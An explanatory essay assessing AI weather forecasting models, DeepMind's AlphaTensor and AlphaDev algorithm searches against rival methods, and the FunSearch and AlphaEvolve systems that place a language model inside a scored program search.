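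But FourCastNet could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the network still forecast many category 5 storms in that ocean with pressures well below 970 hPa, though less accurately than the version trained on the full data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics didn't help it forecast these storms, probably because the two kinds get their energy in different ways. The danger is greatest for weather without a close physical counterpart in the training data. The study tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, but GraphCast learns in a similar way.

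### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid blurring by producing many different forecasts. DeepMind's GenCast uses diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does, to produce a possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so GenCast can generate an ensemble.

Other models learn from a score that rewards a good range of outcomes. The usual score is the average distance between the forecasts and the real outcome, minus half the average distance between two forecasts drawn at random, and lower is better. In the storm example, an ensemble with half its forecasts at 30 and half at 10 scores 10 − 5 = 5 whether or not the storm hits, while an ensemble with every forecast at 20 scores 10. DeepMind's FGN, also known as WeatherNext 2, learns from this score.

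In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing GraphCast with HRES is unfair because GraphCast estimates the average outcome, while HRES gives one possible outcome. HRES's lead on record-breaking events may therefore reflect the type of forecast more than its quality.

This can't be the whole explanation. In the storm example, the blurred forecast has a squared error of 100 on the days when the storm hits. A sharp forecast that predicts a hit on only half of those days averages 200, and it would have to predict a hit on more than three-quarters of them to beat the blurred forecast. To beat a blurred model on extremes, a sharp model must therefore either be better at predicting them or be biased towards forecasting them, and Zhang and colleagues found little sign that HRES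 forecast too many.

Wessel and colleagues' main result does not depend on this argument, because they compared ensembles with ensembles. They tested GenCast and FGN against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record was broken and 0 if not. Three days ahead, FGN's score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better.

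| Ensemble | Share of heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|
| ECMWF physics ensemble | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble with statistical corrections | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 11–21% |
| FGN | 9–17% |

Weather centres commonly correct their ensembles statistically before using them, so the corrected version is the fairer baseline. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, but its Brier score for records was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, so the AI models still did better. The study covers a single year and doesn't include cold or wind. Physics World reported that Zhang's team is now running its own tests on AI ensembles.

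For tropical cyclones, the newer models are clearly better at predicting where a storm will go, but not how strong it will get. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. GenCast did so for 78%. Both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble was closer to the true values. The AI models may have learned part of this error from their ERA5 training data, which also underestimates cyclones' peak winds.

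### Tiny errors that should grow

In the real atmosphere, a tiny disturbance grows very fast inside storm clouds and then spreads, and after about two weeks it changes even the largest weather patterns. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however good the observations are.

Selz and Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect. They ran several forecasts from almost identical starting states, with differences a thousand times smaller than the normal uncertainty, and measured how far the winds diverged over three days. In the physics model ICON, the differences grew very fast at first. In Pangu-Weather, the measure of divergence only about tripled and ended up about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If Pangu-Weather were right, forecasts could reach indefinitely far ahead given good enough observations.

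This failure hardly affects daily forecasts. When the differences between starting states were as large as the normal uncertainty, Pangu-Weather and ICON behaved similarly. Selz and Craig wrote that the butterfly effect would become dominant only if weather centres cut the uncertainty in their starting states to 10–20% of its current level.

In their 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast and GenCast. None reproduced the effect in a physically realistic way. In some models small errors grew fast, but this growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when the researchers used a different type of processor. The size and design of the models made little difference, so Selz and Craig suspect the training data is the cause. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly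 Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, also found that AI ensembles struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. A good forecast score is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the physics, and researchers cannot rely on these models to work out how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

### What AI forecasts take from physics models

GraphCast depends on physics-based models. It learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF made with a physics model, and each new forecast starts from an analysis of current conditions that a physics model helped to produce. Without these models, both the record and the analysis would be incomplete. Lam and colleagues wrote that their method should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional forecasting.

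Lam and colleagues also trained versions of GraphCast on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, then tested them on 2021. The versions with more recent data did better, perhaps because they had captured recent changes in the weather.

Some researchers are training networks to forecast directly from observations instead of from a physics-based analysis. Wessel and colleagues report that the first of these models have appeared since 2024, but most AI weather models still start from such an analysis.

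### Results from daily use

ECMWF put its own AI model, AIFS, into daily operation on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that an AIFS forecast takes about 1,000 times less energy than one from the physics model. On 1 July, it added an ensemble of 51 AIFS forecasts. In *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), ECMWF reported that AIFS was better than the physics model for most variables in 2025, with errors 5–15% lower in the medium range. Rainfall forecasts, which the GraphCast comparison had left out, were about 10% better, according to ECMWF's newsletter. That is equivalent to forecasting half a day to a day further ahead.

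The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched AIGFS, a version of GraphCast that it had trained further on its own data, on 17 December 2025. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an emulator of the GFS, NOAA's main physics model. AIGFS uses up to 99.7% less computing than the GFS, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). It also predicts cyclone tracks better, but WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that the first version of AIGFS predicts cyclone intensity less accurately.

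Hurricanes are a particularly good test because the US National Hurricane Center compares every official forecast with what the storm did. In 2025 the center used AI models in its daily work for the first time, including one DeepMind made for cyclones. Its latest annual verification, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, March 2026), compares the models with the official forecasts and with consensus forecasts, which combine several models.

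| DeepMind's hurricane model in 2025 | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead | About as good as the official forecast, which was better at 12 hours and four days |
| Eastern Pacific | Better than the official forecast and every consensus forecast from two to five days ahead | Best single model up to two days ahead, then behind regional physics models |

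The comparison leaves out the season's first two Atlantic storms and first five Pacific storms, because the DeepMind model was not yet available. The official forecasters could also see the model's output, which made them harder to beat. The GFS was among the least accurate models for Atlantic tracks. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* reports that the GFS's average five-day track error was over 500 miles for Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October.

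DeepMind's lead in predicting tracks grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre. DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecasts' at five days. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a consensus forecast that corrects the biases of its component models did best.

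The DeepMind model's forecasts also changed more from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind had the smaller average track error, but Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error does not measure the steadiness of forecasts, which is important to officials deciding whether to evacuate people.

ECMWF's AI model forecast hurricane intensity less accurately than a simple forecast from past averages would have. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction for the single-forecast version, which cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. DeepMind's hurricane model probably avoided this problem because of its training data. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that DeepMind had trained it on 45 years of cyclone records as well as general weather data.

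Daily use has confirmed that AI can forecast most weather variables and cyclone tracks better than leading physics models, with a tiny fraction of the computing power. This strongly supports the existence claim, because the forecasts were made before the weather happened and forecasters had good alternatives. Daily use has not shown that AI can replace physics models, and ECMWF still runs and upgrades its own. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that in initial tests, NOAA's hybrid ensemble, which combines AI and physics models, consistently beat both its AI ensemble and its physics ensemble.

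## Testing AlphaDev's and AlphaTensor's algorithms against rival methods

A new algorithm is much easier to test than a new crystal. A computer can run a sorting program on every possible ordering of its inputs to check that it works, then time it. A system that searches for algorithms can therefore score its own attempts millions of times without training data from people, and there are no hidden test answers that could leak into its training. Comparison with simpler methods still matters, as it did for AlphaChip, because if a simpler method finds the same algorithm, the result is still sound but deep learning deserves less of the credit.

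DeepMind built two such systems on top of AlphaZero. AlphaTensor (2022) searches for ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaDev (2023) for short sorting routines.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Neural networks and scientific programs multiply matrices constantly, so small speedups add up. Each entry of the product comes from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. If A and B are 2×2 matrices and C is their product, the top right entry of C is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so computing C this way takes eight.

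In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, write out the seven products and explain how to combine them:

| Products | Entries of C |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
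| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

The top right entry, for example, is m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct answer, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

Strassen's method needs extra additions, but it can still save time when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying those takes far longer than adding them. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. Applying the method to the grid, and then to each multiplication of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

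### How AlphaTensor got to 47

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game. The game starts with a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that describes how to multiply matrices A and B to get C. A one at position (i, j, k) means that entry i of A times entry j of B is one of the terms added to get entry k of C. For 2×2 matrices, the table is 4×4×4 and contains eight ones.

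Each move stands for one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of A's entries, a combination of B's entries, and the entries of C that will use the product of the two. The program then subtracts that product's contribution from the table. The player tries to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible, and Strassen's method does it in seven. A table of zeros also proves that the method is correct, because the chosen products add up to exactly the right answer.

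Most games of interest have more than a trillion possible moves at each turn. AlphaTensor's neural network picks out some promising ones and estimates how many more moves the player will need. A tree search uses these moves and estimates to look ahead, and the network trains on the finished games. DeepMind also trained it on puzzles made backwards, by choosing random moves and adding up their contributions, so the solution was known from the start.

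AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. As far as Fawzi and colleagues knew, nobody had improved on the 49 multiplications that Strassen's method needs. The saving compounds in larger matrices. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, applying the new method repeatedly takes about 229 million multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method and 1.07 billion for the ordinary one.

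The 47-multiplication method doesn't work for ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor's best method for those still needed 49, though *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) cites a later method that needs 48. AlphaTensor set records in ordinary arithmetic for some other sizes. For example, it found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 multiplications, when the previous best method needed 80.

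Fewer multiplications don't always make a program faster, and Communications of the ACM described AlphaTensor's results as "more theoretical than practical at this point". But AlphaTensor can also search for methods that run fast on a particular chip. ActuIA reports that these methods multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than commonly used algorithms on an Nvidia V100 and a Google TPU v2.

### A random search that beat AlphaTensor

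AlphaTensor had also cut the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵*, got it down to 95. (The title strings together the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors.)

Their program takes a correct method and keeps rewriting it at random, without a neural network. Suppose the method uses two products with the same first factor, *xy* and *xz*. The program can calculate *x*(*y* + *z*) instead of *xy*, and subtract *xz* wherever the method used *xy*. This change, called a flip, leaves the number of multiplications the same. But after many flips, two products sometimes become similar enough to merge. For instance, if the method uses *xy* and *xz* only as a sum, the single product *x*(*y* + *z*) can replace both.

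Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 multiplications by starting from AlphaTensor's method, which uses 96. They also found a new method for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications. For that search they started from the ordinary method with 64 and did not build on AlphaTensor's. But they already knew that 47 was possible, which gave them a reason to keep searching below 49.

Other researchers have since improved the flip method. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the modulo 2 records for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices now come from this method, including 93 multiplications for 5×5. AlphaTensor's record of 47 still stands for 4×4, but Medley and colleagues' program gets from 64 multiplications to 47 in about 40 seconds on average, using one modern graphics processor.

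Deep learning was therefore not needed to find a method with 47 multiplications. AlphaTensor still deserves credit for finding one first, more than 50 years after Strassen's algorithm. But a random search did better on 5×5 matrices within days, which is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's (2022) description of AlphaTensor as "surpassing the realm of human intuition".

### How AlphaDev writes a program

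To sort a long list, a program usually splits it into shorter and shorter pieces, then sorts the shortest ones with a small routine. AlphaDev writes these small routines in assembly, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. One instruction might copy a number from one register (a storage slot inside the processor) to another, or compare two numbers.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev's game, in which a computer tests the program after every added instruction. Besides correctness, the reward can depend on either the program's length or its measured speed. One wrong instruction can make the whole program incorrect, so trying instructions at random rarely works.

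AlphaDev's network estimates which instructions are likely to be good and how well the finished program will perform. A tree search tries possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and training adjusts the network to make the choices the search favoured. The network also predicts running time, so Mankowitz and colleagues had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Training took up to two days on as many as 16 TPU cores, with up to 512 other processes playing the game.

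"Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning" compared AlphaDev's sorting algorithms with sorting networks, the best human designs. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order.

| Numbers to sort | AlphaDev's instructions | Human design's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
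| 5 | 42 | 46 |

### The instruction AlphaDev removed

Justine Tunney's *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023) lists the instructions for sorting three numbers and marks the one AlphaDev found unnecessary. The table below traces that program on two inputs, with the registers renamed F, L, M and H.

| Instructions | F, L, M, H for input 1, 3, 2 | F, L, M, H for input 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
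| Load the three numbers into F, M and H (3 instructions) | 1, –, 3, 2 | 3, –, 1, 2 |
| Copy M to L. Compare H with M. If H is smaller, copy H to L, then M to H (4) | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 1, 2 |
| Copy F to M. Compare H with F. If H is smaller, copy H to M, then F to H (4) | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 2, 3 |
| **Copy M to F (1, removed by AlphaDev)** | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 2, 3 |
| Compare M with L. If M is smaller, copy L to M. Otherwise copy L to F (3) | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 3 |
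| Store F, M and H as the sorted list (3) | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

In the first example, F already holds the right number, so the copy changes nothing. In the second, the program copies 2 into F and then immediately overwrites it with 1. The copy is unnecessary for every input. It could only matter if M were smaller than L, because otherwise the program overwrites F. When the program makes the copy, L holds the smaller of the second and third inputs, and M holds either the first input or the larger of the other two. So if M is smaller than L, M must be the first input, which F has held since the start.

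This is a real but small discovery. Someone who suspected that this program was too long could delete each of its 18 instructions in turn and test the rest on all six orderings, which takes only 108 runs. The hard part is thinking to check, and writing the program in a form that still sorts correctly after one instruction is deleted.

After the AlphaDev paper came out, some people reported that a chatbot had found the same trick. That would not be surprising if its users had shown it the human program, because shortening a working program is far easier than writing one from nothing, as AlphaDev did. DeepMind's own tests are consistent with this. Mankowitz and colleagues found that a random search starting from a good human program matched AlphaDev's program lengths for sorting three, four and five numbers and used less computing power, but it failed to find the shortest programs when it started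 from nothing.

### From 70% faster to 1.7% faster

DeepMind's engineers translated AlphaDev's sorting routines into C++ and submitted them to the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools. The library's maintainers accepted them, making the first change to its sorting routines in more than a decade. Mankowitz and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 70% for lists of five numbers and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

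*AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms* gives some of the timings. They must be times per number, since no processor could sort a quarter of a million numbers in 61 nanoseconds.

| Length of list | Old code (nanoseconds) | New code (nanoseconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.43 | 1.96 | 64% |
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | 71% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 1% |

The gain shrinks on long lists because most of the sorting time goes to splitting the list, and the new routines handle only the shortest pieces. If the new routines cut the time spent sorting those pieces by 70% but the total time by only 1.7%, that work originally took roughly 2.4% of the total. In Tunney's simplified version of the new library code, pieces of 6 to 32 numbers go to a different routine, so many pieces never reach AlphaDev's code.

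The missing instruction explains little of even the 70% improvement. The old library code used branches, points where the program goes one way or another depending on a comparison. Processors predict which way a branch will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong. The new code has no branches. For four numbers, AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the human design, and Tunney's translation shows that the routine added to LLVM is an ordinary sorting network of five compare-and-swap steps. The new code still took 64% less time than the old library code, so this reduction must have come from removing the branches.

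Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already applied this idea in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015). They used branch-free sorting networks for the short pieces in quicksort, a common method for sorting long lists, and reported significant speed-ups. DeepMind deserves credit for getting the idea into LLVM. But because AlphaDev didn't invent it, the company was overselling when it described AlphaDev's algorithms as "surpassing those honed by scientists and engineers over decades" (Google DeepMind, 2023).

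How much the routines help also depends on the rest of the program. Tunney added them to a homemade quicksort and found that it ran about 7% faster without them. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) used them to make quicksort 1.5 times as fast on some large lists, but those lists were already in order and the baseline was classical quicksort.

### Shorter and faster programs from rivals

Mankowitz and colleagues reported proving by brute force that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presented a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program with no branches. The second relies on a small lookup table and some more complicated instructions that AlphaDev did not use. Ullrich and Hack's *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2024) later confirmed that 17 is the minimum for programs limited to copies,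 comparisons and conditional copies. The proof was right, but Mankowitz and colleagues should have stated that condition alongside it.

Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version and found that AlphaDev's routine took 6–29% longer, depending on the processor and compiler. The C++ version compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine, which shows that a shorter program isn't necessarily faster. Neri did not claim to have invented this version, because someone had very likely written it before.

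Ullrich and Hack tested program length as a proxy for speed much more thoroughly. They generated all 5,602 of the shortest programs for sorting three numbers and timed them alongside AlphaDev's, Neri's and several handwritten ones. Although the 5,602 programs have the same length, the slowest took almost twice as much time as the fastest. AlphaDev's program ranked 1,494th overall for speed.

| Program for three numbers | On its own | Inside quicksort | Inside mergesort |
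|---|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and Hack's fastest | 5.8 ms | 759 ms | 1,223 ms |
| AlphaDev's | 6.7 ms | 787 ms | 1,297 ms |
| Neri's | 7.1 ms | 776 ms | 1,220 ms |
| Handwritten, using C++'s swap function | 6.6 ms | 778 ms | 1,318 ms |

AlphaDev's program was faster than Neri's when each ran on its own, but slower when they ran inside either of the two larger sorting methods. The handwritten version performed about as well as either program. Using different instructions made a bigger difference. An ordinary sorting network built from the processor's minimum and maximum instructions took 5.3 milliseconds, less than the fastest of the 5,602 programs.

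### Whether deep learning was needed

Ullrich and Hack found their programs with a classical search on an ordinary computer. Their method tracks what a partial program does to every ordering of the input. For three numbers, it starts with six arrangements, and the program is finished when they have all become the same sorted list. The search extends the partial programs that leave the fewest different arrangements. It discards any program that has lost one of the numbers or has the same effect as an earlier one.

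| Numbers to sort | Ullrich and Hack's search | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | About 17.5 hours |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaDev, because Ullrich and Hack left out the instructions that load and store the numbers, which made the search easier. They also knew what AlphaDev had found, and they designed their shortcuts specifically for sorting. But AlphaDev also used rules written by people, such as one that stopped it from making two comparisons in a row.

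AlphaDev looks better against more general methods. Ullrich and Hack tried several, including constraint solvers, planning programs and an existing random search. None could write a program to sort four numbers, even those given a week on a large computer. After two weeks of checking, their own search showed that no shorter four-number program exists with the available instructions, which explains why AlphaDev had failed to find one.

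For short lists of fixed length, deep learning produced results without a search designed specifically for sorting. Once people had designed such a search, it was faster than deep learning and found better programs.

The case for deep learning is better for routines that accept lists of varying length. These routines need branches, which make a program's length an even worse guide to its speed. AlphaDev's routines for up to three, four or five numbers were 4–6% faster than the human versions. Given three or four numbers, its routine for up to four sorts the first three and then inserts the fourth if there is one, while the human version uses a separate sorting network for each length. DeepMind's random search found slower programs than AlphaDev did in all three cases, even when it started from a good human program. Ullrich and Hack's search covered only programs without branches, so it does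 not show that a classical method could have matched these results.

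## Judging FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which put a language model inside a search

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each search for one kind of algorithm. Two later systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), can work on any problem whose answers a program can score. Both are hybrid systems in which a general language model writes the candidate answers. Advocates of AI tools can say that people set the problem and the system does nothing beyond it, while advocates of general AI can reply that the system would find far less without a general model.

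### How the search works

Both systems follow the same steps:

1. **Set the problem.** A person writes an evaluator, the program that scores candidate answers, and a starting program, which has to run but can be very bad.
2. **Pick earlier programs.** The system selects a few programs from its store, favouring those with high scores.
3. **Ask for a variation.** It shows them to a language model, which writes a new program or edits an old one.
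4. **Run and score.** A computer runs the new program, and the evaluator scores the result. If the program crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the system discards it.
5. **Store the rest.** The system keeps good programs in separate populations called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of its islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.
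6. **Repeat** steps 2 to 5 thousands or millions of times.

Language models often write things that look right but are wrong. In this loop, if the evaluator is correct, a wrong program gets a low score or none, and the mistake wastes only the time it took to write and run the program. The model can fail almost every time as long as it occasionally succeeds. Nobody has to trust its reasoning, because the evaluator tests the answer itself.

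### Cap sets and bins

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tested FunSearch on the cap set problem, which the mathematician Terence Tao once called "perhaps my favourite open question". The problem is to find how big a set of points can be if no three of them are in a line. Such a set is called a cap set. Each point is a list of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and three different points are in a line if their numbers add up to a multiple of three in every position.

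For *n* = 2 there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding any of the other five points makes a line. For example, (2,2) forms a line with (0,0) and (1,1), because 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 in both positions. The card game Set, which Scientific American used to introduce the problem, is the *n* = 4 version. Each card has a shape, a colour, a shading and a number of symbols, with three options for each, and players look for three cards in a line. The largest cap set has 20 of the 81 cards.

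For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 points, far too many to try every combination. The largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Only four of 140 runs succeeded.

In FunSearch, the language model wrote only the function that sets each point's priority. Romera-Paredes and colleagues supplied the rest of the program, which adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. A bad function can therefore produce a small cap set, but not an invalid one. The paper's results took about a million samples from the language model.

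FunSearch produces a short program that people can read and learn from, not just a list of points. This mattered in a related search for "admissible sets", which show how to combine small cap sets into large ones. These sets give a lower bound on the capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap sets grow as *n* increases. FunSearch first raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that its program treated certain positions in the lists alike. They limited the search to sets with that symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the gain came after people had spotted a pattern in the code. The best upper bound is 2.756, so a large gap remains.

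Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch on bin packing, where a program must place items that arrive one by one into as few bins as possible. The usual method, best fit, chooses the fullest bin with enough room. Suppose an item takes up 30 units, one bin has 36 units free and another has 70. Best fit uses the first bin and leaves a gap of 6 units, which may never be filled. FunSearch's rules typically use a nearly full bin only when the item would fill almost all the remaining space, so they would probably choose the second bin.

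| Test data | Extra bins with best fit | Extra bins with FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| OR1, the standard set with the fewest items | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4, the standard set with the most items | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 100,000 items with sizes typical of computing jobs | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The percentages are relative to a lower limit on the number of bins that even a program given every item in advance would need. FunSearch's rules did well on far more items than the search used, which is a good sign. But best fit is a modest baseline because it ignores which sizes are common, while FunSearch developed its rules on data much like the test data. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention earlier computer-evolved rules that also beat best fit, but leave them out of their main comparison.

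### What changed in AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the system's white paper, describe a much bigger version of the same loop.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function of up to 20 lines | Whole files with hundreds of lines |
| Language model | Small and fast | Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed, Gemini 2.0 Pro for quality |
| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
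| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |

AlphaEvolve can also evaluate programs in stages, starting with small, easy tests and running the tests that need more computing only on programs that do well. Because it needs far fewer samples than FunSearch, it can spend around 100 hours of computing on scoring a single program.

People can also use the loop less directly, by having it write programs that search for an answer. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve this way in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, giving each program a fixed time such as 100 seconds. One slow request to the language model then produces an ordinary program that makes millions of fast attempts. Each new program tries to improve the best answer so far, so early programs can explore widely and later ones can make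 fine adjustments.

### Forty-eight multiplications

Novikov and colleagues improved the records for multiplying 14 sizes of matrix. In the best-known case, AlphaEvolve multiplied two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. But a post on the MaplePrimes forum, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, points out that Winograd had got to 48 in 1968 with this trick:

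a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right side replaces the left side's two products of an *a* and a *b* with one product of two sums. The other two products on the right each use numbers from only one matrix, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them many times. In 1970, Waksman reduced the count to 46 multiplications.

AlphaEvolve's result still counts because Winograd's trick works only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Multiplying out the right side gives b₂a₂, where the left side has a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the trick can't be applied to a large matrix by treating it as a 4×4 grid of blocks. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, and its advantage grows with the size of the matrix. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes about 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method.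 Novikov and colleagues mention the earlier methods and this limitation in a footnote, quoted in the Julia programming forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*.

In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) showed that complex numbers were unnecessary by converting AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only rational numbers. They also note that someone had already announced a similar result. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48-multiplication method for complex numbers and lists a method with 47 as an unsolved problem.

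The practical value is small. AlphaEvolve's method uses 1,264 additions and Strassen's uses 318, according to the MaplePrimes post, before any simplification. Most software uses neither, because the ordinary method makes better use of a computer's memory and is usually faster.

### Dozens of open problems

The white paper reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%. It improved the answer to the kissing number problem, for example, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, the answer is 6. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Mathematicians have proved that the answer in 11 dimensions is at most 868. AlphaEvolve finds examples and doesn't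 prove that better ones are impossible, so it isn't designed to lower that limit.

Georgiev and colleagues, who included Tao, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have got any one of these results in a few months, but that the team needed only a day or two for each, even though they weren't experts in many of the fields. In the same article, Tao warned that AI's mathematical successes sit in "a big sea of unreported failures", which makes this unusually complete record more valuable.

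Some records didn't last long. One problem concerns how nonnegative functions overlap with shifted copies of themselves, and its best lower bound was 0.88922. A quick AlphaEvolve run raised the bound to 0.8962, and two mathematicians using ordinary gradient methods soon raised it to 0.901564. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer and reached 0.961.

The results also depended heavily on advice from the researchers. In one search for a small set of points with a special property, AlphaEvolve got stuck well short of the best known size. The researchers ran it again, telling it only that the better size was possible, and it eventually reached it. On another problem, it made no progress until they gave it code for a known construction. Georgiev and colleagues found that it always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it.

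Mathematicians have also learned things from AlphaEvolve that they had not asked about. In October 2025, a group studying the ways a set of items can be ordered asked it for examples that scored highly on a measure of complexity. Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code overnight. When the number of items was a power of two, the code shrank to about five lines, and the mathematicians recognised that it was building enormous many-dimensional cubes. One of them, Geordie Williamson, said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years".

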